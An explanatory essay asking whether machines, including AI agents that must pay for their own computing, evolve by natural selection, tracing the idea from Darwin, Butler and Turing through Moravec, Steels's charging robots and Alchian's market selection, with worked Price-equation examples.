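# Can having to earn a living make machines evolve like organisms?

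## What must be true of a population before it can evolve by natural selection?

A population evolves by natural selection when some of its heritable variants leave more descendants than others, without anyone choosing which ones do. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859 to explain how plants and animals become suited to the conditions they live in. Since the nineteenth century, people have also applied it to machines. They argue that machines should evolve too, because owners keep and copy the ones that cover their costs and scrap the rest. Recently, people have extended the argument to AI models, which companies often build by altering earlier models, and to AI agents, which are programs that use such a model to take actions over many steps, such as buying, selling or writing code. Some agents have to pay for their own computing from what they earn, and stop running when the money is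 gone.

A population can evolve by natural selection only if its members differ, they pass on their differences, and those differences affect how many copies each member leaves. A machine can earn a lot of money even if its population doesn't meet these conditions.

### Breeders, owners and nature

Darwin divided selection into three kinds in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants. In methodical selection, a breeder has a standard in mind and picks the parents of each generation to approach it. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the ones they value least, without intending to alter the breed. Darwin's example in the *Origin of Species* is a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. Over many owners and many years, this changes the breed. In natural selection, the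 third kind, the struggle for existence determines which individuals survive and breed, and no person takes part.

Methodical and unconscious breeders both practise what biologists now call artificial selection, since people decide which variants reproduce. Unconscious selection is the closer precedent for machines that must earn a living. A haulage firm that reorders the truck model that cost least to run and sells the others does not intend to alter trucks, just as the dog owner did not intend to alter pointers.

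Few theorists of selection think that human choice disqualifies machines from the start. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant even within biology, because preference and choice play a large part in many cases that everyone calls natural, such as a peahen choosing a mate. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), an essay written in about 1971 and published posthumously, argues for a definition that makes no reference to preferences or decisions. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen) extends the idea to society and agrees that selection in the scientific sense leaves room for choice. The presence of a chooser does matter for control, because a breeder, unlike a drought, can adopt a new standard or stop breeding.

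### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what a population needs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to these conditions:

1. Variation. The members of the population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness. The variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

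While all three hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will change.

A meadow in a dry country shows why each condition is needed. Suppose that some plants have deep roots and others shallow ones, that seedlings take after their parents in this, and that drought kills many of the shallow-rooted plants before they set seed. The next generation will have a larger share of deep-rooted plants. Without variation, if every plant had shallow roots, drought could kill half of them and the next generation would still have shallow roots. Without heredity, if root depth depended only on the soil where a seed fell, the deep-rooted plants would still leave more seed, but their seedlings would have the same mixture of root depths as the other plants' seedlings, so the meadow would not change. If there were enough rain, both kinds would leave equal numbers of seedlings, and the proportions would hold steady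 apart from luck, however closely the seedlings resembled their parents.

For machines, it matters just as much that the conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still evolve if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, a boom in which every program prospers can change the mix of programs if some multiply faster than others. The conditions also don't specify what kind of thing must evolve, so the unit of selection (whatever varies, gets copied and succeeds or fails) could be a gene, an organism, a program, a model or a firm.

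Godfrey-Smith shows that Lewontin's third condition, which requires fitness itself to be heritable, is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height is heritable, the population grows taller, even if height has no effect on the number of offspring next year. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. It sets no fixed standard of accuracy, so a program's offspring can meet it without being exact copies.

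Fitness also depends on how quickly a type reproduces. If one type of cell splits in two every day and another every second day, each cell of either type leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. Yet the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.4, and the first soon far outnumbers the second. For anything that a computer can copy in seconds, the rate of copying may matter more than the number of copies in a lifetime.

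Even when a population meets all these conditions, it may not change. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Twelve individuals are divided equally into rich, middling and poor. Two of the rich leave two offspring each, two of the poor leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Wealth is strongly heritable, but some of the rich have middling children and some of the middling have poor ones, so the new generation again has four in each class. Selection raises the average wealth, but the children who are poorer than their parents lower it by the same amount.

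### The Price equation

To see how much of a change selection accounts for, and how much comes from somewhere else, one needs a formula that keeps the two apart. Price published one in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of some trait in one member of the parent population, and z̄ is the average of z over all the parents.
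- Δz̄ is the average among the descendants minus the average among the parents. This is the change to be explained.
- w is the number of descendants one parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Dividing by w̄ turns a raw count into fitness relative to the rest of the population.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when parents with high values of the trait leave more descendants.
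- Δz is the average trait among one parent's descendants minus that parent's own value.
- E means the average over all parents. In E(wΔz) each parent counts in proportion to the descendants it leaves, so a parent with none drops out.

The first term is the part of the change due to selection. The second covers whatever happens between parent and offspring.

Suppose four programs earn money and reinvest 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of their income in their own business, so the average share, z̄, is 0.50. They leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively, where a program that keeps running without copying itself counts as leaving one copy. The average number of copies, w̄, is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing.

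Suppose first that the copying is exact. The new population reinvests 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of 0.65. In the formula, each program's setting times its number of copies gives 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, which also average 0.65. Subtracting w̄ times z̄, which is 0.50, leaves a covariance of 0.15. Every copy matches its parent, so every Δz is zero and the second term is zero too. The formula therefore gives a rise of 0.15, from 0.50 to 0.65.

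If the installer instead resets every copy to a factory default of 0.5, the same programs succeed as before and the covariance is still 0.15. But the second program's copy is now 0.1 above its parent, the third's is 0.1 below, and the fourth's two copies are each 0.3 below. These differences add up to 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.6, which averages −0.15 over the four parents. The two terms cancel, so the mean stays at 0.50. The reset also removes the differences between the programs, so another round would have nothing to select.

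Finally, suppose every program leaves exactly one copy while the owner raises each setting by 0.2. The number of copies no longer varies with the setting, so the covariance is zero. Every Δz is 0.2, and the mean rises to 0.70.

| Case | Selection term | Parent-to-copy term | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | +0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Copies reset to 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
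| Owner raises every setting | 0 | +0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The largest rise in the table occurs without selection, though anyone who saw only the averages might well pick it as the best example of evolution. In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call this kind of change transformational, because the collection changes when each member does, as the universe changes because every star in it ages. Darwin's principle was variational, meaning that the members differ, some types persist while others disappear, and the proportions shift even if no individual changes.

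A population that learns changes as the stars do, because each member changes. If each program noticed that reinvestment pays and raised its own setting by 0.2, the arithmetic would be the same as when the owner raised the settings. Learning by trial and error can be hard to distinguish from natural selection, because it also involves trying variants and keeping the good ones. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* locates the difference in how good variants are kept. In learning, something central, such as a brain, registers a good result and repeats the behaviour that led to it; the behaviour does not itself produce more behaviours. Learning can still provide heritable differences for the next round of natural selection if some programs learn more than others and their copies start with the learned setting.

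The reset case is awkward in another way, because there is selection but the average does not evolve. The market rewards thrift among the programs, but their copies all revert to the default, so the population meets Lewontin's condition that fitness vary with traits but not his condition that this variation be inherited. The difficulty is partly one of terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry explains that some writers use the term for one part of the process, which they may identify with the covariance, and others for the whole cycle, including inheritance. The reset programs undergo natural selection only in the narrow sense.

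Critics have complained that the equation explains nothing. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, one that can fool people into thinking they have modelled a system when they have only redescribed it. Frank, who used the word "tautology" first, accepts the label but not as a criticism. He says the equation restates the total change exactly and is useful because it separates that change into parts. That seems right, but it limits what the +0.15 can prove. We cannot always use Price's equation to predict the next round from its own output, as we can with the replicator equation, a simpler formula that assumes perfect copying. It also doesn't identify causes. The covariance would still be 0.15 if the program that reinvested 0.8 left two copies because it happened to find a rich customer, or if the thrifty programs also happened to run on faster code and only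 the speed mattered.

Price's definition excludes the lucky customer because it requires success to be non-randomly related to the trait. He thought a shopper would feel cheated to learn that "selected" eggs had been picked at random. Godfrey-Smith goes further, arguing that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help to produce the differences in reproduction. This also excludes the passenger, a trait that accompanies success without contributing to it. A correlation between earnings and copies is therefore weak evidence of natural selection until someone shows that the trait brought in the earnings and that the earnings caused the copying.

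### Sorting and building

If the exact-copying case is repeated many times and the thriftiest program always does best, the average share reinvested will rise to 0.8 and stop. No program will ever reinvest 0.9, because none did at the start. Once every program reinvests 0.8, selection has no differences left to act on. Hugo de Vries, one of the founders of genetics, thought selection could never do more than this. He wrote in 1906 that natural selection "is only a sieve", which eliminates the unfit after something else has made the step forward.

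*Evolution and Natural Selection* replies that selection can make a complex trait more likely to arise by multiplying its precursors. Suppose that an eye needs many genetic changes, and that some animals carry all but the last. While those animals are rare, the last mutation is unlikely to occur in one of them. If the near-complete version is already useful for something, selection makes it common, and there are then many more animals in which one further mutation would complete the eye. Selection never produces the mutation, but it changes what mutation is likely to produce. This requires the precursors to increase in absolute numbers, so a sieve is a poor comparison because it only removes things, whereas selection among organisms also multiplies them.

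Repeated selection matters more than it may seem. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses an example that Richard Dawkins made famous, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second should expect to wait about 10^25 years to find the phrase. If each correct letter stays put once found, the wait is about ten minutes. Even a billion searchers making a billion random tries each could expect to find a phrase of only about twelve letters.

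The search must therefore keep its gains, which requires errors to stay below a critical rate that Arthur calls the error threshold. Above that rate, correct letters slip back faster than new ones accumulate, and the search becomes random again. The intermediate steps may also have to work. HEAD becomes TAIL in four changes if any string of letters is allowed, but if every step must be an English word, the route goes through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. For organisms, the equivalent of a real word is a viable offspring. For a machine that must earn a living, it would be a version that at least covers its costs, and evolution by small steps might never reach a design that does so only when complete.

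Evolution by natural selection depends on what the survivors produce as well as on which members die, so a population that merely shrinks lacks part of the process. Price observed that "select" originally meant to pick out a subset, as one picks good apples from a bowl, and that Darwin had stretched the word, because offspring are new things and not part of the old set. Arthur gives the example of gravel poured through a stack of ever finer meshes. Only the smallest grains reach the bottom, but the last mesh alone would have given the same result. A slump that bankrupts the less efficient half of an industry also raises average efficiency only by removing members. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody breeds. On balance he would not count this as evolution by natural selection, though he admits a grey area.

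Machines differ from livestock in where new variants come from. Darwin said of the breeder that "man does not attempt to cause variability" and works with whatever turns up. Engineers do cause it. They produce directed variation, new versions designed to solve a problem, whereas mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. Directed variation does not violate Lewontin's conditions, none of which requires variation to be random. But as Godfrey-Smith notes, selection may explain less when the variants are already likely to work, and if every new version were an improvement by design, most of the explanation would lie with the designers.

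### Does anything have to reproduce?

Lewontin thought that a population must have reproduction and heredity before it can evolve by natural selection. In his account of the origin of life, complex molecules that could not promote their own production had neither, so they could not evolve this way. Selection could begin with coacervates, droplets that grow by taking in material from the water around them, but only because they also divide.

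Some biologists and philosophers now argue that reproduction should not be a requirement. They point to things that seem well adapted but have few or no offspring, such as Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that has spread as a single clone for thousands of years. The most ambitious example is Gaia, the Earth's living system considered as a whole. Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that there is only one Gaia and it has no offspring, so it cannot have evolved by natural selection. Arthur answers that persistence can take the place of reproduction. His conditions for cumulative selection are that a thing's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that the variation stays below the error threshold. The combination lock meets these conditions with a population of one. Arthur is willing to let biologists keep the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce,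 and suggests that "learning" might suit the other cases, though he has reservations about that name.

In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated populations whose members do not reproduce. Small environments produce units of two types, A and B, and at regular intervals an extinction destroys all the units. Each A makes its environment more likely to produce A's later, somewhat as a beaver's dam alters the stream for later beavers, and this effect persists after the extinction. In the first runs, the environment began by producing B's at twice the rate of A's, and the B's had no such effect. With unlimited resources, A's made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions. When B's also made their own type more likely, but half as strongly, the A's still came to outnumber the B's,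 though with limited resources they took more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share.

Further runs tested this effect against durability. When neither type left a mark, B's that lasted 20 time steps outnumbered A's that lasted 10. When only the A's left marks, they took over. When both types left marks and the A's mark was twice as strong, the two settled at similar numbers. Doubling the strength of the A's mark again let them outnumber the B's before the first extinction. In the last experiment, the researchers joined a hundred environments in a grid, only one of which made A's at the start, and gave each unit a 1 per cent chance of drifting to a neighbouring environment at each extinction. The A's dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had nearly driven out the B's after 35.

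Papale and colleagues conclude that heredity is one form of memory, their term for whatever keeps the mix of types in a population fairly stable over time. The simulations show that the idea is coherent. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the rule that A's encourage more A's was written into the program. As Papale and colleagues acknowledge, the simulations also contain no new mutations, so they show only the sorting of existing types. It remains to be shown whether marks on an environment could support the long accumulation of changes that builds an eye.

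Papale and colleagues insist that a self-sustaining network of chemicals does not multiply just by maintaining itself and getting bigger. Likewise, a program that stays profitable for ten years or a company that doubles in size has persisted without leaving a descendant. Under Lewontin's conditions, such survivors evolve by natural selection only once something copies them, including their differences. Under Arthur's, a single program might qualify if its settings drifted at random and profitable settings lasted longer. On the view that Papale and colleagues defend, a type of machine could spread without any machine serving as the pattern for another, if each one sold left behind mechanics who knew how to repair it and shops that stocked its parts, so that the next buyer was more likely to choose the same type. The evidence would then be in the workshops, because there would be no line of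 descent among the machines.

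## Who first argued that machines evolve because they must pay their way?

In July 1860, less than a year after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the American botanist Asa Gray used boats to explain natural selection in a review of the book for *The Atlantic*. Owners fit an old boat with a new rig or rudder. Old boats wear out or sink, and people choose the best sorts for each use and improve on them. In time one primitive boat gives rise to scows, skiffs and sloops, while the types in between disappear. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce, describes this as perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the development of technology. Gray used the analogy only to make Darwin's theory clear, and he recognized that real boats can't reproduce. They would pass on their variations, he wrote, "if boats could engender".

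Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in 1863. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he added the pressure to make a profit to his argument.

### Butler on machines and their owners

Butler first published the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, under the pen name Cellarius. He described machines as a naturalist might describe animals, with all of them descended from the lever. He saw the watch as a shrunken descendant of thirteenth-century clocks, and thought that if everyone came to use watches, clocks would die out as the ancient reptiles did. Some machines have useless parts, which he compared to the rudimentary organs that reveal an animal's ancestry. He made the claim about selection in a single clause, writing that "subservience to the use of man" had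 done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants, and he left it to better-qualified people to work this out.

Samuel Butler developed the argument in *Erewhon*, a satire about a traveller in an unknown country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. The narrator reproduces parts of the treatise that persuaded them to do it, and the economic argument appears in *The Machines*, chapter 24 in the Standard Ebooks edition. It begins with the objection that machines will always be our servants, because they work only for our advantage and a machine that stops being useful is "doomed to extinction". The treatise accepts that usefulness decides which machines survive, but denies that this keeps people in charge, because people now depend on machines so heavily that they would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make them.

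The treatise next explains why people cannot simply stop improving machines. Those who use machinery wherever it is profitable do best, and anyone who keeps inferior machines or fails to invent better ones falls behind. Animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weaker ones die. Machines cannot struggle, but according to the treatise they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Rivalry between owners therefore affects machines much as rivalry between animals affects animals. A mill owner with slow looms loses business to one with fast looms, so mill owners scrap slow looms whether or not they care about the future of looms. Butler's owners have to choose the best machines or be ruined, whereas Gray's boat owners chose the best boats because they liked them better.

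Butler then addressed Gray's difficulty, that machines do not breed. He replied that red clover cannot breed unaided either, because it needs the humble bee (the bumblebee) to carry its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the reproductive system of machines in the same way. The comparison also applies to selection, though Butler did not need it to. Bees favour flowers that reward them with nectar, so their self-interest helps to select among flowers, as the mill owner's helps to select among looms.

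But the bee only carries pollen from one plant to another, whereas an engineer can change the design. The seedlings resemble their parents because of what is in the pollen and the ovule. The comparison answers the objection that machines need outside help to reproduce, but it does not show that new machines resemble old ones, as Lewontin's condition of heredity requires. An engine built from the drawings of one that sold well will resemble it, but an engine designed from scratch may not.

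Butler saw part of this problem. A machine may make thimbles, he admitted, but no thimble was ever made by a thimble or will ever make one. He offered several replies:

- A butterfly does not produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly.
- Most ants never breed. They gather food while a few others reproduce, and some classes of machine might likewise do all the breeding for the rest.
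- A steam engine is more like a city than a single animal. Specialised machines breed each of its parts, and another department of the system puts the parts together.

The butterfly is a poor comparison because its egg eventually becomes another butterfly, while a thimble does not develop into anything else. The ants are closer, but sterile workers are related to the ants that breed, so a colony whose workers do well can pass on the traits that made them good workers. The nearest equivalent for machines is that when a loom does well, its manufacturer gets more orders and builds more looms to the same pattern. Butler's argument depends more on this link between orders and the patterns that get built than on machines producing other machines.

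Butler was less consistent about who would control the breeding. In the 1863 letter he said that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better than to see two steam engines produce young. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. People would live comfortably because the machines would still need them for feeding, repairs and reproduction.

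### How seriously did Butler mean it?

On 11 May 1872, soon after *Erewhon* came out, Butler wrote to Darwin to explain that readers had misunderstood its chapters on machines. He called the theory that machines were about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He included it in the novel to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd claim plausible by departing from strictly scientific methods. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, which defends religion by comparing it with the course of nature. Samuel Butler hid this aim partly because *Erewhon* already contained as much heresy as he dared to print.

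Butler repeated the denial publicly in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he regretted that reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book they were aimed at, though he still declined to name it. He then promised Darwin a copy of the new edition, in which he had set himself straight about the machines, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's summary of his next letter.

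What Butler told Darwin is strong evidence about the prophecy but weaker evidence about the mechanism. He called it absurd that machines would replace people and become a higher form of life, but he did not say the same of the idea that profit decides which machines people keep. He also worked on the supposed joke over nine years, enlarging the 1863 letter for a London paper in 1865 and rewriting it again for the novel. In another 1865 article, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he instead described machines as extra limbs of the human body that change how people evolve. In 1901 he recalled that this view had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he considered quite sound. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

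Butler said he had built his argument to be plausible, which is still a useful warning to anyone who borrows it. Much of that plausibility comes from words such as "stomach", "breed" and "extinct", which make a machine sound like an organism before anyone has checked whether the machine's descendants resemble it.

### Marshall's machine that found its own fuel

Around 1867, Alfred Marshall gave a talk called *Ye Machine* to the Grote Club, a discussion society, in which he described a machine that needed no owner. Marshall was then a young Cambridge mathematician and later became one of the founders of neoclassical economics. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the talk at length. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind one could explain mechanically, and his imaginary machine learned by association. It contained many wheels, and whenever two of them turned together, it joined them with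 a band. Each repetition tightened the band, until one wheel could set the other moving.

Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, and that these descendants varied slightly by accident. Those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and so stay active longest. He concluded that natural selection "would thus be in full operation".

Marshall's version comes closest of the nineteenth-century versions to Lewontin's conditions. His machines vary, they resemble their parents, and their differences affect how long they run. The only further assumption needed is that machines that run longer make more copies. Nobody has to judge or buy the machines, but they don't earn anything either. They gather fuel as an animal gathers food, and Marshall even imagined one that discovered how to dig for coal in places where no one had thought to look. His talk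 was not published until 1994, so it had little chance to influence anyone outside Cambridge. George Eliot reached a wide public with a similar idea in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), whose narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Butler suspected her of taking the idea from *Erewhon*.

### Turing's experimenter

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, put a person back in charge of selection. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he asked how one might program a computer to converse well enough to pass for a human. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate he thought sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, and he wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

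Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one version, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing saw an "obvious connection" with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" corresponds to natural selection.

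Biologists today would call the process in the third equation artificial selection. Turing knew it differed from natural selection, since he went on to explain why his method should be faster. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter can measure them sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it. This is directed variation, and the better the experimenter is at it, the less selection is needed.

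Turing distinguished this process from each child machine's education, in which a teacher sends it signals of reward and punishment. The machine becomes more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward, and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. So a machine can improve by learning while the experimenter compares it with others and picks the best. An observer who saw only the final machine could not tell how much each process had contributed.

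Money plays no part in Turing's scheme. His experimenter rejects machines that learn badly, however cheap they are to run. But Turing knew Butler's older argument and referred to him in a 1951 talk. Turing's scheme would become Butler's if paying customers judged the machines instead of the experimenter.

### Robots told to earn a living

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a forecast that centered on the customer. His earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), discussed evolution more generally. It predicted that robots would carry on human culture by themselves, including the work of building and improving robots. Human DNA would then no longer have a role, because it would have lost an evolutionary race to "a new kind of competition". The passage describes a race between genes and culture, not robots competing with one another for income.

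He was more specific about money in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*. He expected robots with the general competence of human beings to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and their owners to be able to give them very broad instructions, such as "earn a living", "make more robots" and "make a smarter robot". A robot could earn a living for years without making a copy of itself, or make many copies with someone else's money. Earning affects which robots become common only if something connects it to copying, such as an owner who spends a successful robot's profits on more of the same kind.

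Moravec then turned from robots to companies that robots would run without human staff. Future versions of existing law, taxes and consumer demand would shape them. The law lets a corporation own property and make contracts but gives it no right to life, so competitors can put it out of business. It survives by maintaining assets that earn enough to cover its expenses. Moravec thought that by the middle of the twenty-first century, the largest expense would be tax and most of the income would come from "choosy human customers".

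The customers would need money too, and Moravec saw that total automation might leave them without any. Robots do not go to restaurants or hire entertainers, so wages would stop flowing from industry to everyone else. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. He proposed taxing the robot companies and paying the proceeds to the public as a pension, lowering the retirement age until the pension covered nearly everyone. Companies would then compete for money that the state had collected from them, and human voters would choose the tax laws, which would give voters a large say in what a robot company had to do to survive.

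Moravec expected people to keep these companies in line by building laws into their software, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and adjusting them until they worked as intended, rather than by relying on bankruptcy. These adjustments make it hard to say how much of the change he foresaw would be evolution, and the word "shaped" covers selection, learning and redesign. Selection happens when the market eliminates companies with unpopular products. A company learns when it notices falling sales and changes its product, and it is redesigned when its owners install a new rule.

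Moravec's book *Robot* (1998) has the same mixture. In his online preview of the book, he wrote that each advance in robotics would bring its makers and users wealth and competitive advantages. Butler gave the same reason for owners to keep improving their machines. Moravec also wrote that machines had already "earned livings" by making scientific, medical and financial decisions, though presumably their owners kept the money. For the more distant future, he distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people would induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint, to which the future would belong. *The Futurist* magazine summarised the book in 1999 and called intelligent machines our "evolutionary heirs". Machines are heirs in that sense because they learn human skills and values, but a population of robots evolves by natural selection only if robots also inherit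 from other robots.

### A niche in the market

David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist who studied how animals divide their time and energy, compared an animal's ecological niche with a robot's place in the market. An animal's niche is the conditions in which its species can survive, including its food and competitors. A robot's equivalent would include the people willing to pay for its work and the rival products they could buy instead.

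A robotic lawnmower, for example, has to return to its charger before the battery runs out, and it also has to cut grass well enough and cheaply enough for people to buy it. A mower that spends all day beside its charger will never run down, but nobody will buy another. Sales matter more for evolution because they give the manufacturer a reason to build more mowers of that design, whereas a full battery only keeps one mower going.

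In the mid-1990s McFarland built a small world in which robots had to work for their electricity. He built it with Luc Steels, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Brussels who later wrote about AI systems that could evolve. They took the idea from Grey Walter, a British cyberneticist. In 1949 Walter and his technician, "Bunny" Warren, had built two electronic tortoises called Elmer and Elsie. Simple sensors connected to motors let them avoid obstacles, move towards a light and park in a hutch to recharge. When their batteries ran low they zigzagged back to the hutch, and when they met they seemed to dance, because each was attracted to and repelled by the other. The tortoises had to find their electricity but did not have to do anything in return for it.

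Steels described the Brussels experiment in the magazine *Cabinet*. Each robot had two motors, a battery, processors and sensors for touch, visible light and infrared. A lamp marked the charging station, so a robot could reach it by heading for the light. The arena also held boxes with infrared lamps inside, which drew on the same energy supply as the charging station. When a robot pushed against a box, the box's lamp went out, leaving more energy for charging. After a while the lamp came back on, and a robot had to push the box again.

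The researchers could control how much work the robots had to do by setting how much energy the boxes consumed and how soon the lamps came back on. They chose settings under which a robot could not survive alone, because the boxes would drain the supply while it was charging. A robot that ran out of energy "simply died".

Two robots solved the problem by taking turns, one charging while the other pushed boxes. When the working robot was exhausted, it went to the station, pushed the other one out and took its place, and the other then went to work on the boxes. Steels and his colleagues could not program the length of a turn in advance, because the batteries' properties were unknown and changed with time. Each robot monitored the energy at the station while it charged, then worked harder next time if there was too little and a little less if there was plenty left over. Eventually the robots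 divided their time almost optimally, with roughly equal periods of work and charging.

Then one robot began to work much less. It roamed the arena and only occasionally pushed a box, while its partner pushed for twice as long and nearly collapsed. The two had started with the same hardware and software, and no one had programmed either to exploit the other.

Steels traced the outcome to a feedback loop. Pushing a box is not easy, since a robot has to detect it, drive to it and hit it. Suppose the first robot has bad luck and pushes less effectively for a while. The second finds less energy at the station, so it works longer. The first then finds more energy than it needs and works less, so the second has to work even longer.

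A simplified calculation shows how this can happen while the total amount of work stays about right. Suppose each robot gets exactly the charge it needs when its partner does ten minutes of useful pushing. After each round, each robot corrects its own next shift by half of its partner's shortfall or surplus. In one round, the first robot does only nine minutes of useful pushing.

| Round | First robot (minutes) | Second robot (minutes) | Total |
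|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 20.0 |

The shortfall in the total halves every round, but the gap between the robots grows by half. Each robot's rule corrects the amount of energy in the arena but makes the division of labour more unequal. By this calculation, the gap would widen until the first robot did nothing at all. The real robots settled at about two to one, so something the calculation leaves out must have held the gap there. Steels concluded that gross inequalities can develop even when the rules are fair and everyone starts out equal.

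He called the change a "steady evolution towards exploitation", using "evolution" in the everyday sense of gradual development. The robots did not evolve in the biological sense, because none had offspring. They worked under real economic pressure and could die if they earned too little, but each one changed by adjusting its own behaviour, like the programs in the earlier example that detected that reinvestment was profitable and raised their own settings. If one robot had died, no copy of the other would have replaced it, and the other would soon have died too, since neither could live alone.

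Reproduction alone would not have made exploitation spread. Both robots ran the same program, so new robots built with that program would have been no more likely to live at another's expense if they were copied from the more comfortable robot than if they were copied from the one close to collapse. If the researchers had also copied what the comfortable robot had learned, two such copies in one arena would both have worked too little at first, found the station short of energy, and had to work longer.

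## Do markets select firms and products as nature selects organisms?

A market comes closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than the Brussels robots, which could not turn spare energy into another robot, because a firm can turn spare money into a second factory and its rivals can copy what it does. Economists have argued since 1950 about how close markets come. Most wanted to defend or attack the standard assumption that firms choose whatever brings in the most profit, which managers plainly don't know enough to do, rather than to show that firms evolve.

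### Survival by realised profit

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that nobody could follow an instruction to maximise profit in an uncertain world. Suppose one plan offers a higher average return but might ruin the firm, while another offers a lower average return with little danger. Each plan has a range of possible profits, only one of which will happen, so neither is clearly more profitable. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) therefore looked at how the economy selects firms instead of how firms choose plans. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. A survivor only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

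Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago and pick their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though no driver knew it or changed course. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too. But no traveller recruits another, so the petrol only determines which of the original drivers keep going.

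In his wage example, which is closer to business, wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that the workforce has stayed the same. Firms that already use more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm becomes more mechanised even though no firm has bought a machine. Levins and Lewontin would call this change variational.

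Alchian added imitation to get from sorting to evolution. Managers look for what successful firms have in common and copy it, so an industry ends up with a conventional mark-up or a "proper" advertising policy. Some copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy. Alchian concluded that imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. But imitators don't know which of a firm's habits made it successful, so they will also copy habits that didn't help.

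Alchian also warned against inferring skill from survival. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century therefore proves little about its management unless we know how many firms started and how large their risks were.

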